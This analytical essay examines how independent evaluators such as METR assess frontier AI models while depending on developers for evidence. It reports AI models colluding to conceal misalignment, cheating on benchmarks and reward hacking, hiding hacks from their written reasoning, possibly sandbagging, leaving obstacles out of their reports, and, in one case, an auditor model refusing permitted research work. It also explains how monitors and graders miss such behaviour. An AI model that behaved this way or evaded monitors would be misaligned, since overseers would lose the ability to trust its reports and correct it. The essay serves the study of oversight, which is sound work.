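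If GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on the benchmarks whose scores OpenAI shared, those scores were probably too high, so scores close to those of other leading models would still suggest that it wasn't far ahead. A weak setup, or deliberate underperformance by the model, would be more serious because either would lower the scores. METR would have to rely on OpenAI's assurances about elicitation and training to rule those out, so the scores and the assurances are not independent evidence. OpenAI could also have chosen which scores to share, though nothing suggests that it left out unfavourable ones.

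The trend has a different weakness, which is that it can make an ordinary result more believable but can't show that a particular model is ordinary. Evaluators most need to detect sudden jumps in capability, and assuming that the trend continues means assuming that no jump has happened. METR's conclusion was reasonable for June 2026, but it rested on much less independent evidence than its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did.

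METR also based its view of the model's behaviour on OpenAI's reports of internal incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. That inference depends on OpenAI having reported candidly. If a developer reports no incidents, the model may have behaved well, the monitoring may have missed something, or the company may have kept quiet. METR wrote that it would be more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not resolve this, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

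The difficulty also does not seem specific to one model. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on METR's evaluations of public models and reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. As outside tests become less useful, evaluators will probably have to rely more on what developers give them.

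### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much deeper access for its assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which it published on November 5, 2026. This is hard to judge from outside because a company may use its best models internally long before the public sees them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the project from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

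METR did not test Anthropic's unreleased models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that METR neither asked for nor received access to them and worked from records and interviews instead. In Shlegeris's terms, the project was almost entirely evidence analysis. Anthropic could decline individual requests for data, but METR received more data than it expected and kept control of its methods and conclusions.

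The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier scores were too low, the true acceleration at Anthropic could be larger or smaller than 1.9, depending on which scores were wrong.

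According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models made a lasting acceleration more plausible and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. So some of the most informative points on the graph were scores for models that METR never ran. An outsider can retest the released models to check their scores, but has to trust Anthropic for the rest.

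Staff opinion was again a poor guide. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in which staff estimated that Anthropic's best internal model made their own work roughly 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can write code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run, and may spend the time saved on experiments that produce nothing useful.

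Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was very unsure of that figure. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to more complex work.

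METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are. But, as Brinsa reports, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

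METR's conclusion could still be right despite the redactions. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case than the published benchmarks do. That is plausible, because METR's team saw both and still settled on a figure of about two, but outsiders cannot confirm it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

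The result could help or hurt Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press), and investors might welcome faster progress. But faster progress could mean that its models had reached a level at which its own safety policy called for more caution.

Because of that second concern, a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report matters. Benzinga (2026) reported that, in the public version, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast. METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes as giving a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but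 also wrote in the private version that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the private version's indicators.

The public statement described the figure as "less than two", which was true of the actual figure, 1.97, but would also have been true of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect that the threshold had been crossed.

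## What goes wrong when an AI model summarises or grades the evidence?

When METR doubted a survey summary or a redacted report, it could ask the Anthropic staff who wrote it what they had left out. Evaluators also rely on text that one AI model has written about another, and mistakes in that text are harder to trace. AI models do three jobs of this kind.

| What the model does | Who chooses the model | What the evaluator no longer sees |
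|---|---|---|
| Summarises a chain of thought, which replaces the raw text | The developer | The original words, and so anything the summary omits |
| Scores transcripts or flags suspicious ones | The evaluator in its own tests, the developer in the developer's | In practice, most of the transcripts that the grader did not flag |
| Runs tests as an agent and writes up the results | Whoever runs the agent | Failed attempts and missing data that the write-up leaves out |

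An evaluator that distrusts its own grader or agent can replace it or go back to the logs. But if the developer supplies a summary of reasoning and withholds the original, the evaluator can't redo the summary or check it against the original.

### Why evaluators ask for raw reasoning

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. In one sentence of a 3,000-word chain of thought, the model notes that the tests use only ten inputs, so the program could store the ten answers. A 100-word summary might describe the model as studying the tests and choosing an efficient approach. That would be accurate, but it would omit the only sentence the evaluator needed, even though nobody meant to hide it.

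A summary can also remove strange wording that can be a sign that a model's reasoning is becoming harder for people to follow. METR found odd phrases such as "code illusions" in the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a summary in ordinary English would probably leave them out.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that a model's reasoning can change how a good result should be interpreted. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of some of its skills. The model still answered almost every question correctly, so it showed little sign of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. But OpenAI reports that in 52% of these samples, and none of the comparison samples, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the reasoning that the model suspected an alignment test. The model may have answered honestly because it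 suspected a test, and its answers alone would not have revealed this.

The UK's AI Security Institute got a reassuring result that it couldn't interpret. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research, and counted how often each one mentioned that it might be in a test. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did. However, the institute had the full chain of thought only for the Anthropic models, and GPT-5 writes little other text while it uses tools. GPT-5 may have suspected nothing, or it may have had suspicions that the institute couldn't see.

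For these reasons, METR used its assurance checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm that METR had access to raw reasoning, not summaries. OpenAI says it has made reasoning available to METR and Apollo since GPT-5. But that access can have conditions. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the version with visible reasoning came without "zero data retention", a promise not to store what a customer sends. An evaluator may not want to run secret test tasks without that promise. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, none from its largest set of tasks.

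### Google's training error

Raw reasoning is useful only if the model writes down what it is doing, and training can discourage this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details.

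The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. Google measured the effect in a small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- features of the model's solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common;
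- the share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. Hacks the model discussed fell from about 89 to 80, while hacks it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. An evaluator who counted only discussed hacks would have reported a small improvement, and one who searched for hacking terms would have reported a large one, although the behaviour was getting worse.

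Google also looked at a comparable run in which the training process could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. This is one small experiment, so the figures may not apply to a large model. But even at the start, the reasoning did not mention about one hack in nine.

The result is relevant to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had trained the model against the reward hacks it caught, and found that mentions of hacking in the reasoning fell at the same rate as hacks in the code. Anthropic argued that mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacks. METR was not convinced, because it wasn't obvious what rates to expect. Google's run somewhat supports Anthropic's argument, because mentions fell while hacking increased. But Anthropic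 could compare only the hacks and mentions it had caught, so it would have missed both if the model hid them well.

Some models may also be able to control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a benchmark of this ability, and that the benchmark did not exist when Google released the model. Models may in future do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. If much of the reasoning happens this way, even the complete chain of thought will leave much of it out.

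Raw text is still better than a summary. If a summary contains no mention of a shortcut, an evaluator can't tell whether the model took no shortcut, took one without mentioning it, or mentioned one in a sentence that the summary omits.

### How METR used GPT-5 to check another OpenAI model

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5, another OpenAI model, to find cheating by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The monitor read 385 runs and flagged 27. METR's staff reviewed the 27 and confirmed that 14 were cheating. Counting the 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours and 48 minutes to about 2 hours and 45 minutes, so a monitor that missed many of them would have left the estimate noticeably too high.

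METR had tested the monitor on known cases of cheating by other models, and it caught 95% of them. If it did equally well on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 14 confirmed cases imply a total of about 15, so it missed about one. If it caught only 70%, the total was 20 and it missed six. Reviewers can't tell which figure is right from the flagged runs, because any missed cases are among the 358 runs that weren't flagged.

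A grader may assess a model from the same developer less reliably. The two models may have learned from similar data and feedback, so the grader may treat the other model's shortcuts as normal. It may also favour output that resembles its own. An evaluator that uses a grader through a developer's API also depends on that developer to keep the grader unchanged.

On the other hand, METR chose the monitor, tested it and had people check what it flagged, so OpenAI did not control the conclusion. The likely error was also on the safe side, because undetected cheating would have made GPT-5.1-Codex-Max look more capable than it was, and METR was trying to establish that the model was not too capable.

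METR ran a GPT-5 monitor on 51 of the 81 transcripts with visible reasoning to look for sandbagging, and read the other 30 manually. The monitor flagged seven transcripts, all of them false alarms. Undetected sandbagging would be more dangerous than a false alarm because it would make the model look weaker than it is. METR had previously found that the monitor caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it would miss about one in five even if real sandbagging resembled them.

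An evaluator could reduce the risk of shared blind spots by running a second grader from another developer and reading the transcripts where the two disagree. Confidentiality may prevent this, because the second grader would send the reasoning of one company's unreleased model to a competitor. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own computers would avoid that problem, though it might be a weaker grader.

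When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report, it also tried to find out how accurate the company's monitors were. It considered testing them on its own collection of transcripts, but the misbehaviour in those transcripts differed too much from what Anthropic was monitoring for. METR recommended that Anthropic test its monitors on incidents that people had identified, or on models deliberately trained to misbehave. Without such tests, a report that a monitor found nothing is hard to interpret.

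### Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic built

Some evaluators use a developer's software to run and grade an entire test. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for finding misbehaviour such as deception. The evaluator gives Petri a short description of a scenario. An auditor model then holds a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tools. Afterwards, a judge model scores the transcript.

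According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool comes with over 170 scenarios and 38 scoring dimensions. The judge scores each dimension from 1 to 10 and writes a justification that cites particular messages. Those citations make the scores easier to check than bare numbers. Users can also write their own scenarios and dimensions.

Anthropic has handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, and no longer maintains it. Mitchell (2026) reported the transfer on May 8 in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Anthropic wanted Petri to remain independent of any AI company so that others would see its results as neutral. Meridian Labs now works on it with the UK institute's Red Team. The institute is also the main outside user that Anthropic names, and had already used a pre-release version to test Sonnet 4.5.

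The transfer removed Anthropic's control over the code, but evaluators still need models to act as auditor and judge. Meridian Labs' own example uses two Claude models in these roles to test OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Users can choose other models, and they should at least check whether their results depend on the choice. Anthropic has also used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so it knows the built-in scenarios well. A developer could adjust its product to a known test, even unintentionally, as with the rating agencies' published software. Evaluators can avoid some of this risk by writing their own scenarios.

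The UK institute's study of sabotage shows that an auditor model can influence a test. The institute used Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor throughout because it had done best in early trials, so an Anthropic model ran the tests of three Anthropic models, including itself. The institute told the auditor to look for misalignment, and the auditor sometimes made harmless tasks more provocative. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and some models refused the changed task. When the institute removed the instruction to look for misalignment, refusals fell for Sonnet 4.5 but rose slightly for the Opus 4.5 preview.

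The auditor could also go back to an earlier point in a conversation and try again, which it often did when the target refused or mentioned being in a test. Counting only the final version of each conversation would therefore have made such remarks look rarer than they were. The institute instead measured separately what happened in the final version, in any version, and on average across all versions.

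Evaluators that use a developer's model also depend on it agreeing to help. Sonnet 4.5 once refused to format descriptions of the institute's scenarios, objecting to research that involved deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities. In another project, a researcher got Sonnet 4.5 to continue by adding a file that explained why the work mattered, but the Opus 4.5 preview still refused. These refusals were rare, and an open refusal does not distort the evidence. A grader that objected to the work but did it badly instead of refusing would be harder to notice.

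### How reliable are model graders?

The institute also used model graders to look for sabotage, and they flagged a small number of conversations. People reviewed some of these and found only false alarms, usually because the target had given a reasonable justification for a poor choice. Without that review, the institute might have reported that the models occasionally sabotaged research. It couldn't measure how often the graders missed sabotage, because it had no confirmed case to test them on.

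Graders can also respond to things unrelated to quality. *DesignTaste* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who compared model judges with people and examined the judges' biases towards answers because of their position, their length, or the judge having written them.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a simple way to deal with position bias. The researchers tested 14 models on 502 questions, each with two possible courses of action in a research or engineering task. Swapping the order of the options changed many models' answers, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times. A model that always picks the first option scores 50% on an ordinary test with balanced answers but 0% under this rule, while one that guesses at random scores 25%. Evaluators can use the same method whenever a grader compares two outputs.

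Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model that prefers its own work may be right. To show bias, a researcher needs an independent judgement of quality. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from the group's own work and graded the results by hand. It found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for an evaluator that asks a model to grade its own transcripts or those of a closely related model, although Epoch AI's tasks were research work, not tests for misbehaviour.

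Grading becomes harder when the question has no clear answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Wang (2026) reran the test in November and reported that two newer models scored near chance and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

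With 92 pairs, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about 10 percentage points either way, if the pairs are independent. The best model in the original study was therefore barely distinguishable from random guessing, and a score slightly below 50% may also be due to chance. The safest reading is that nobody has shown that models can do this task well. The estimated 77% for humans also means that people often disagree about research proposals, so some of the difficulty comes from the question itself.

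The large gap between the results of TASTE and METR's cheating monitor, which caught 95% of known cases, is consistent with the difference between their tasks. Whether a program contains stored answers is a fairly definite question, and a person can confirm the answer by reading the code. Deciding whether a safety argument is convincing is much closer to the judgement that evidence analysis requires. An evaluator therefore has better grounds for using a model to find suspicious runs than for letting it decide whether a developer's argument is convincing.

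### When an agent writes up the results

An agent that runs a test and reports on it can leave out problems that affected the result. Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to run 100 safety tests, but 20 can't start because a file is missing. The model under test passes 76 of the other 80, and the agent writes that it passed 95%. The calculation is correct, but readers can't tell that a fifth of the tests never ran. If the missing tests were the hardest ones, the result could be badly misleading.

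OpenAI has found this kind of omission in its own models, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. An evaluator that runs the same models in its own harness would have to add similar instructions and check that they work.

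A model may leave out an obstacle without intending to deceive, simply because training rewarded reports of finished work. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. This is one commentator's impression, but if he is right, an evaluator that uses one model to write a report and another to check it could approve a polished report with a serious gap.

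Agents may also choose the wrong things to report. Epoch AI found that the models it tested struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. An evaluator can limit the damage by having ordinary software count the planned, completed, failed and excluded runs directly from the logs. A person can then compare those counts with the agent's report before reading its conclusions.

### How many transcripts should people read?

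Evaluators use models to summarise and grade evidence because people can't read all of it. If each of METR's 385 runs took an hour to read, one person would need almost ten weeks of full-time work, but METR's whole evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks. A full run of Petri's built-in scenarios can produce over 5,000 conversational turns for one model. When it launched Petri, Anthropic argued that possible behaviours were far too numerous and complex for researchers to test manually. Without model graders, evaluators would have to run fewer tests or leave most transcripts unread, and they could miss more misbehaviour than an imperfect grader does.

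People can still check a random sample of summaries against the transcripts, and the formula for employee interviews applies here too. If 2% of summaries omit something important, a person who checks 50 has a 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%, chance of finding at least one of them. An evaluator who checks 50 and finds no omissions therefore can't be confident that the summaries are reliable. Raising the chance to 95% takes 149 transcripts, which at an hour each is nearly four weeks' work for one person, or four days for a team of five.

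This assumes that the reader recognises every omission. If readers notice only 80% of them, the chance of success with 50 transcripts falls to 55%, and they need 186 transcripts to reach 95%. Having two people read the same part of the sample would help to show how many omissions they miss.

Random sampling works for common faults but not for rare ones. If one summary in 1,000 hides a serious incident, checking 50 random transcripts has only about a 5% chance of finding a case, and a 95% chance requires checking almost 3,000. A model grader is more useful here because it can search every transcript for a particular kind of incident. The two methods work well together if people read everything the grader flags, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample gives an estimate of how much the grader misses.

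The evaluator also has to choose the sample and see the raw text. Clayton's reviewers read real loan files, but the banks chose which ones. A developer that won't release all of its model's reasoning could still let the evaluator pick 149 transcripts at random and read them in full, on the developer's premises if necessary.

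## When does reliance on the developer become capture?

An evaluator that reads transcripts on a developer's premises gets better evidence, but it can also become more dependent on the developer, which controls its access. This dependence is harmless if the evaluator can still reach and publish a conclusion that the developer dislikes, and becomes capture if the developer can determine the conclusion.

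### Money, access, information and outlook

The idea of capture comes from the study of government regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the industry it covers, partly because companies have more at stake in each rule than individual members of the public do. The legal scholar James Kwak later described cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, look up to them or share their social circles. A developer could influence AI evaluators in similar ways, although evaluators are not regulators.

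Money is the most familiar influence, and the one that critics of the rating agencies stressed. METR is funded mainly by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept gifts from employees of the leading developers. It does use free tokens from developers, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats such credits as only partly under an evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. It treats philanthropic grants as fully under the evaluator's control while they last.

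An evaluator that takes no money can still fear losing access. Adan and colleagues draw on a 2021 account of "structural capture" by Whittaker, who argued that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even if nobody censors them. In the 12 African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed a project but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access behind it had at most partial independence. This result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to continue the work without risking access.

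The pressure is stronger for some evaluators than for others. A reader of Buck Shlegeris's essay compared third-party assessors with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that stayed quiet about Enron because it didn't want to lose such a big client. Shlegeris agreed that the tension was concerning, but said that losing official relationships with developers would not threaten Redwood Research's existence. METR has more to lose, since most of its evaluation reports came from partnerships with developers.

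A developer that controls the facts can determine an evaluator's conclusion without applying any pressure. An evaluator with plenty of money, guaranteed access and no wish to please anyone will still get the wrong answer if the only available figures are false. Public funding of evaluations would not fix this.

A shared outlook is the hardest influence to detect. Many evaluators share social and professional networks with developers' staff and think about AI risk in similar ways, according to a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who cite the report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that such a "monoculture" would weaken scrutiny. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have also come under attack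 for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has influenced much of AI safety research.

A shared outlook does not always help the developer. Someone who became an evaluator because they feared a catastrophe may be harder on a company than a neutral outsider. The greater danger is that the evaluator and the developer overlook the same things. Kalkar and colleagues argue, for example, that the field's focus on catastrophic risk leaves out AI harms that are more common.

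METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's case on automated research contains a smaller example. Anthropic focused mainly on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, treating that ability as an early warning for other dangerous fields. METR thought this approach was probably right but objected that Anthropic had given no explicit argument for it. METR did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity.

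### A test for capture

The following test is an original synthesis, not an established standard.

1. List the inputs behind the conclusion.
2. Mark the ones that the developer controls and the evaluator cannot check.
3. Suppose that each of these is wrong by a plausible amount, in whichever direction would undermine the conclusion. Then suppose that they are all wrong together, since they come from the same company.
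4. See whether the conclusion survives.
5. Ask whether the evaluator could have published an unfavourable result.

If the conclusion still holds and the evaluator was free to publish, the evaluator's reliance on the developer was ordinary. If the conclusion no longer holds, the developer could have determined it. If the evaluator could not have published unfavorable findings, the developer could have determined which conclusions the public sees. Neither result shows that the developer used this power or that the conclusion is false.

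The second step marks only inputs that the evaluator cannot check. S&P could have checked ABN AMRO's volatility figure, so that input would not be marked. S&P's wish for fees may help to explain why it didn't check, but this was not capture through information. The limit to "a plausible amount" also matters, because a developer could in theory give the evaluator a different model from the one it plans to release, and hardly any conclusion would hold if it did. But outsiders can test the released model and might notice the difference, so the deception would be risky.

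An evaluator whose conclusion fails the fourth step can state the assumption openly, narrow the conclusion or decline to give one. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company can't get a pass by withholding information. Buck Shlegeris says that if an assessor makes its best guess about whatever a developer keeps private, a developer with something to hide gains by keeping quiet. Assuming the worst would be stricter, but he says the ratings would then sometimes be wrong, and the company could discredit them among people who know the facts. This happened when AI Lab Watch, a project that rated developers' safety practices, gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little. Some people at Google DeepMind then found the project's ratings less credible.

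The fifth step is separate because sound evaluations can still mislead the public if only the favourable results are published. Suppose 80 of 100 models are safe, and an evaluator correctly judges 90% of both the safe and the risky models. It reports favourably on 72 safe models and 2 risky ones, and unfavourably on 8 safe models and 18 risky ones.

If the developers block all the unfavourable reports, readers see only the 74 favourable ones. These are as reliable as before, since 97% of them are still about safe models. Readers lose the warnings about the other 26 models, 18 of which are risky. Those who know that the evaluator examined all 100 models can treat a missing report as a bad sign, but others can't tell a blocked report from an evaluation that never took place.

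If the evaluator censors itself, a veto that developers never use can damage the published record more than one they use openly. Suppose the evaluator expects a block and softens half of its unfavourable reports into favourable ones. Readers would then see 87 favourable reports, 11 of them about risky models, compared with 2 out of 74 before.

### Three evaluations by METR

METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's case passes the first part of the test. Anthropic controlled the staff survey, the internal monitoring for faster research and the examples of the model's mistakes, and METR could check little of this. But METR based its agreement on its own tests and the model's public record. If everything from Anthropic had been wrong, METR's conclusion would probably not have reversed, though METR might have had to say "low" instead of "very low", because it had found the company's additional evidence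 helpful.

An evaluator has not been captured by the information it receives if it is prepared to withhold agreement when that information is inadequate. METR said that if it had relied solely on the evidence in Anthropic's original report, it "would likely disagree" with the conclusion. It would have asked for much more information and, if the answers were not good enough, classed some of its objections as critical, meaning severe enough to make it significantly disagree with a report's key conclusion.

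The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 does less well, because METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. If those scores were much too low, METR would have been left with only the long-term trend and a measurement it did not trust. It could then have said little more than that it had seen no clear sign of a jump.

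The related conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research is more reliable, because only a very large error could hide such an ability. OpenAI also had a reason to report the scores accurately, since outsiders could run the public benchmarks after the model's release. METR's positive view of OpenAI's monitoring has much weaker support, because it rested largely on OpenAI's incident reports and outsiders can't retest an incident. OpenAI could have determined that conclusion through what it chose to report, although nothing suggests that it left anything out.

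METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found that progress had accelerated, and that finding holds even without Anthropic's scores for its unreleased models. The case that the acceleration will last is much weaker without those scores. METR's guess about how much of the acceleration AI had caused probably depends even more on what METR learned inside the company.

METR could apply the whole test to this assessment, but Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from completing even the first step. METR's table of the evidence it could and could not discuss is the closest thing readers have to a list of inputs.

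### What could the developers block?

All this work took place under confidentiality agreements, but the developers' powers over publication varied a great deal.

| METR's work | What the developer could block | What METR could still disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's case on automated research (May 2026) | The whole review | That the review was under way, and whether there were any redactions |
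| Evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | Conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information | Anything that depended only on public information |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | Any non-public information | That there were redactions, and whether its findings depended on them |
| Work of the team based at Anthropic (announced October 2026) | Information in narrow categories defined in advance | Whether it considered the redactions justified |

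The May review formally fails the fifth step because Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, though it did not use that right and made no redactions. METR explained that it was still piloting the review process and wanted future agreements to allow redactions only. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made the veto less dangerous, because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared.

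In June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the team would check for confidential information and not judge the conclusions. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR still considered the evaluation an excellent step forward and saw value in trying out methods before adding the friction of formal oversight.

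METR's statements that its conclusions did not change are also assurances, this time from the evaluator, but what METR has published supports them. In May it told the public that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. In June it disclosed GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to conceal misalignment, which it knew about from OpenAI's private incident reports. A company determined to suppress embarrassing material would probably have tried to block that disclosure first.

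However, the statements cover only changes made during the developer's review, not anything that METR might have left out of its draft because it expected an objection. Neither review shows how the developer would have responded to a draft that called its model too dangerous to release, because METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low and found that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" level.

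Confidentiality can also weaken scrutiny within the evaluator. METR has six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. These restrictions help METR keep secrets, and so keep its access, but they leave fewer colleagues who can challenge a draft. For the May review, Anthropic shared its supplementary document with only a small team within METR.

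### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later.

In negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that they still held this position on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

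Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had previously worked with made their own decisions about methods, findings and publications, but it kept a right to review and sign off reports from new firms while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

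The companies worried mainly that embedded staff might take trade secrets to a competitor. That worry is reasonable, since the same few evaluators work with several developers. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a model's training methods may be a company's most valuable secret, but they also determine whether anyone can trust the model's written reasoning.

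Two of the safeguards under discussion could make evaluators more dependent. One would have the company's employees observe the evaluators, which could discourage staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators. The other would stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The evaluator would then depend on a single company for access and would find it harder to tell whether that company's practices were unusual.

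On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work under the new arrangement. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, states that METR's access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams and that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues.

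Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes. It can demand redactions only in categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This is a clear improvement on the general veto of the May review. For the acceleration assessment that METR published three weeks after the announcement, however, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Under the team's terms, Anthropic could still redact something important, because an unusual architecture might be what makes a model hard to monitor. But METR could at least tell readers that it disagreed with the redaction.

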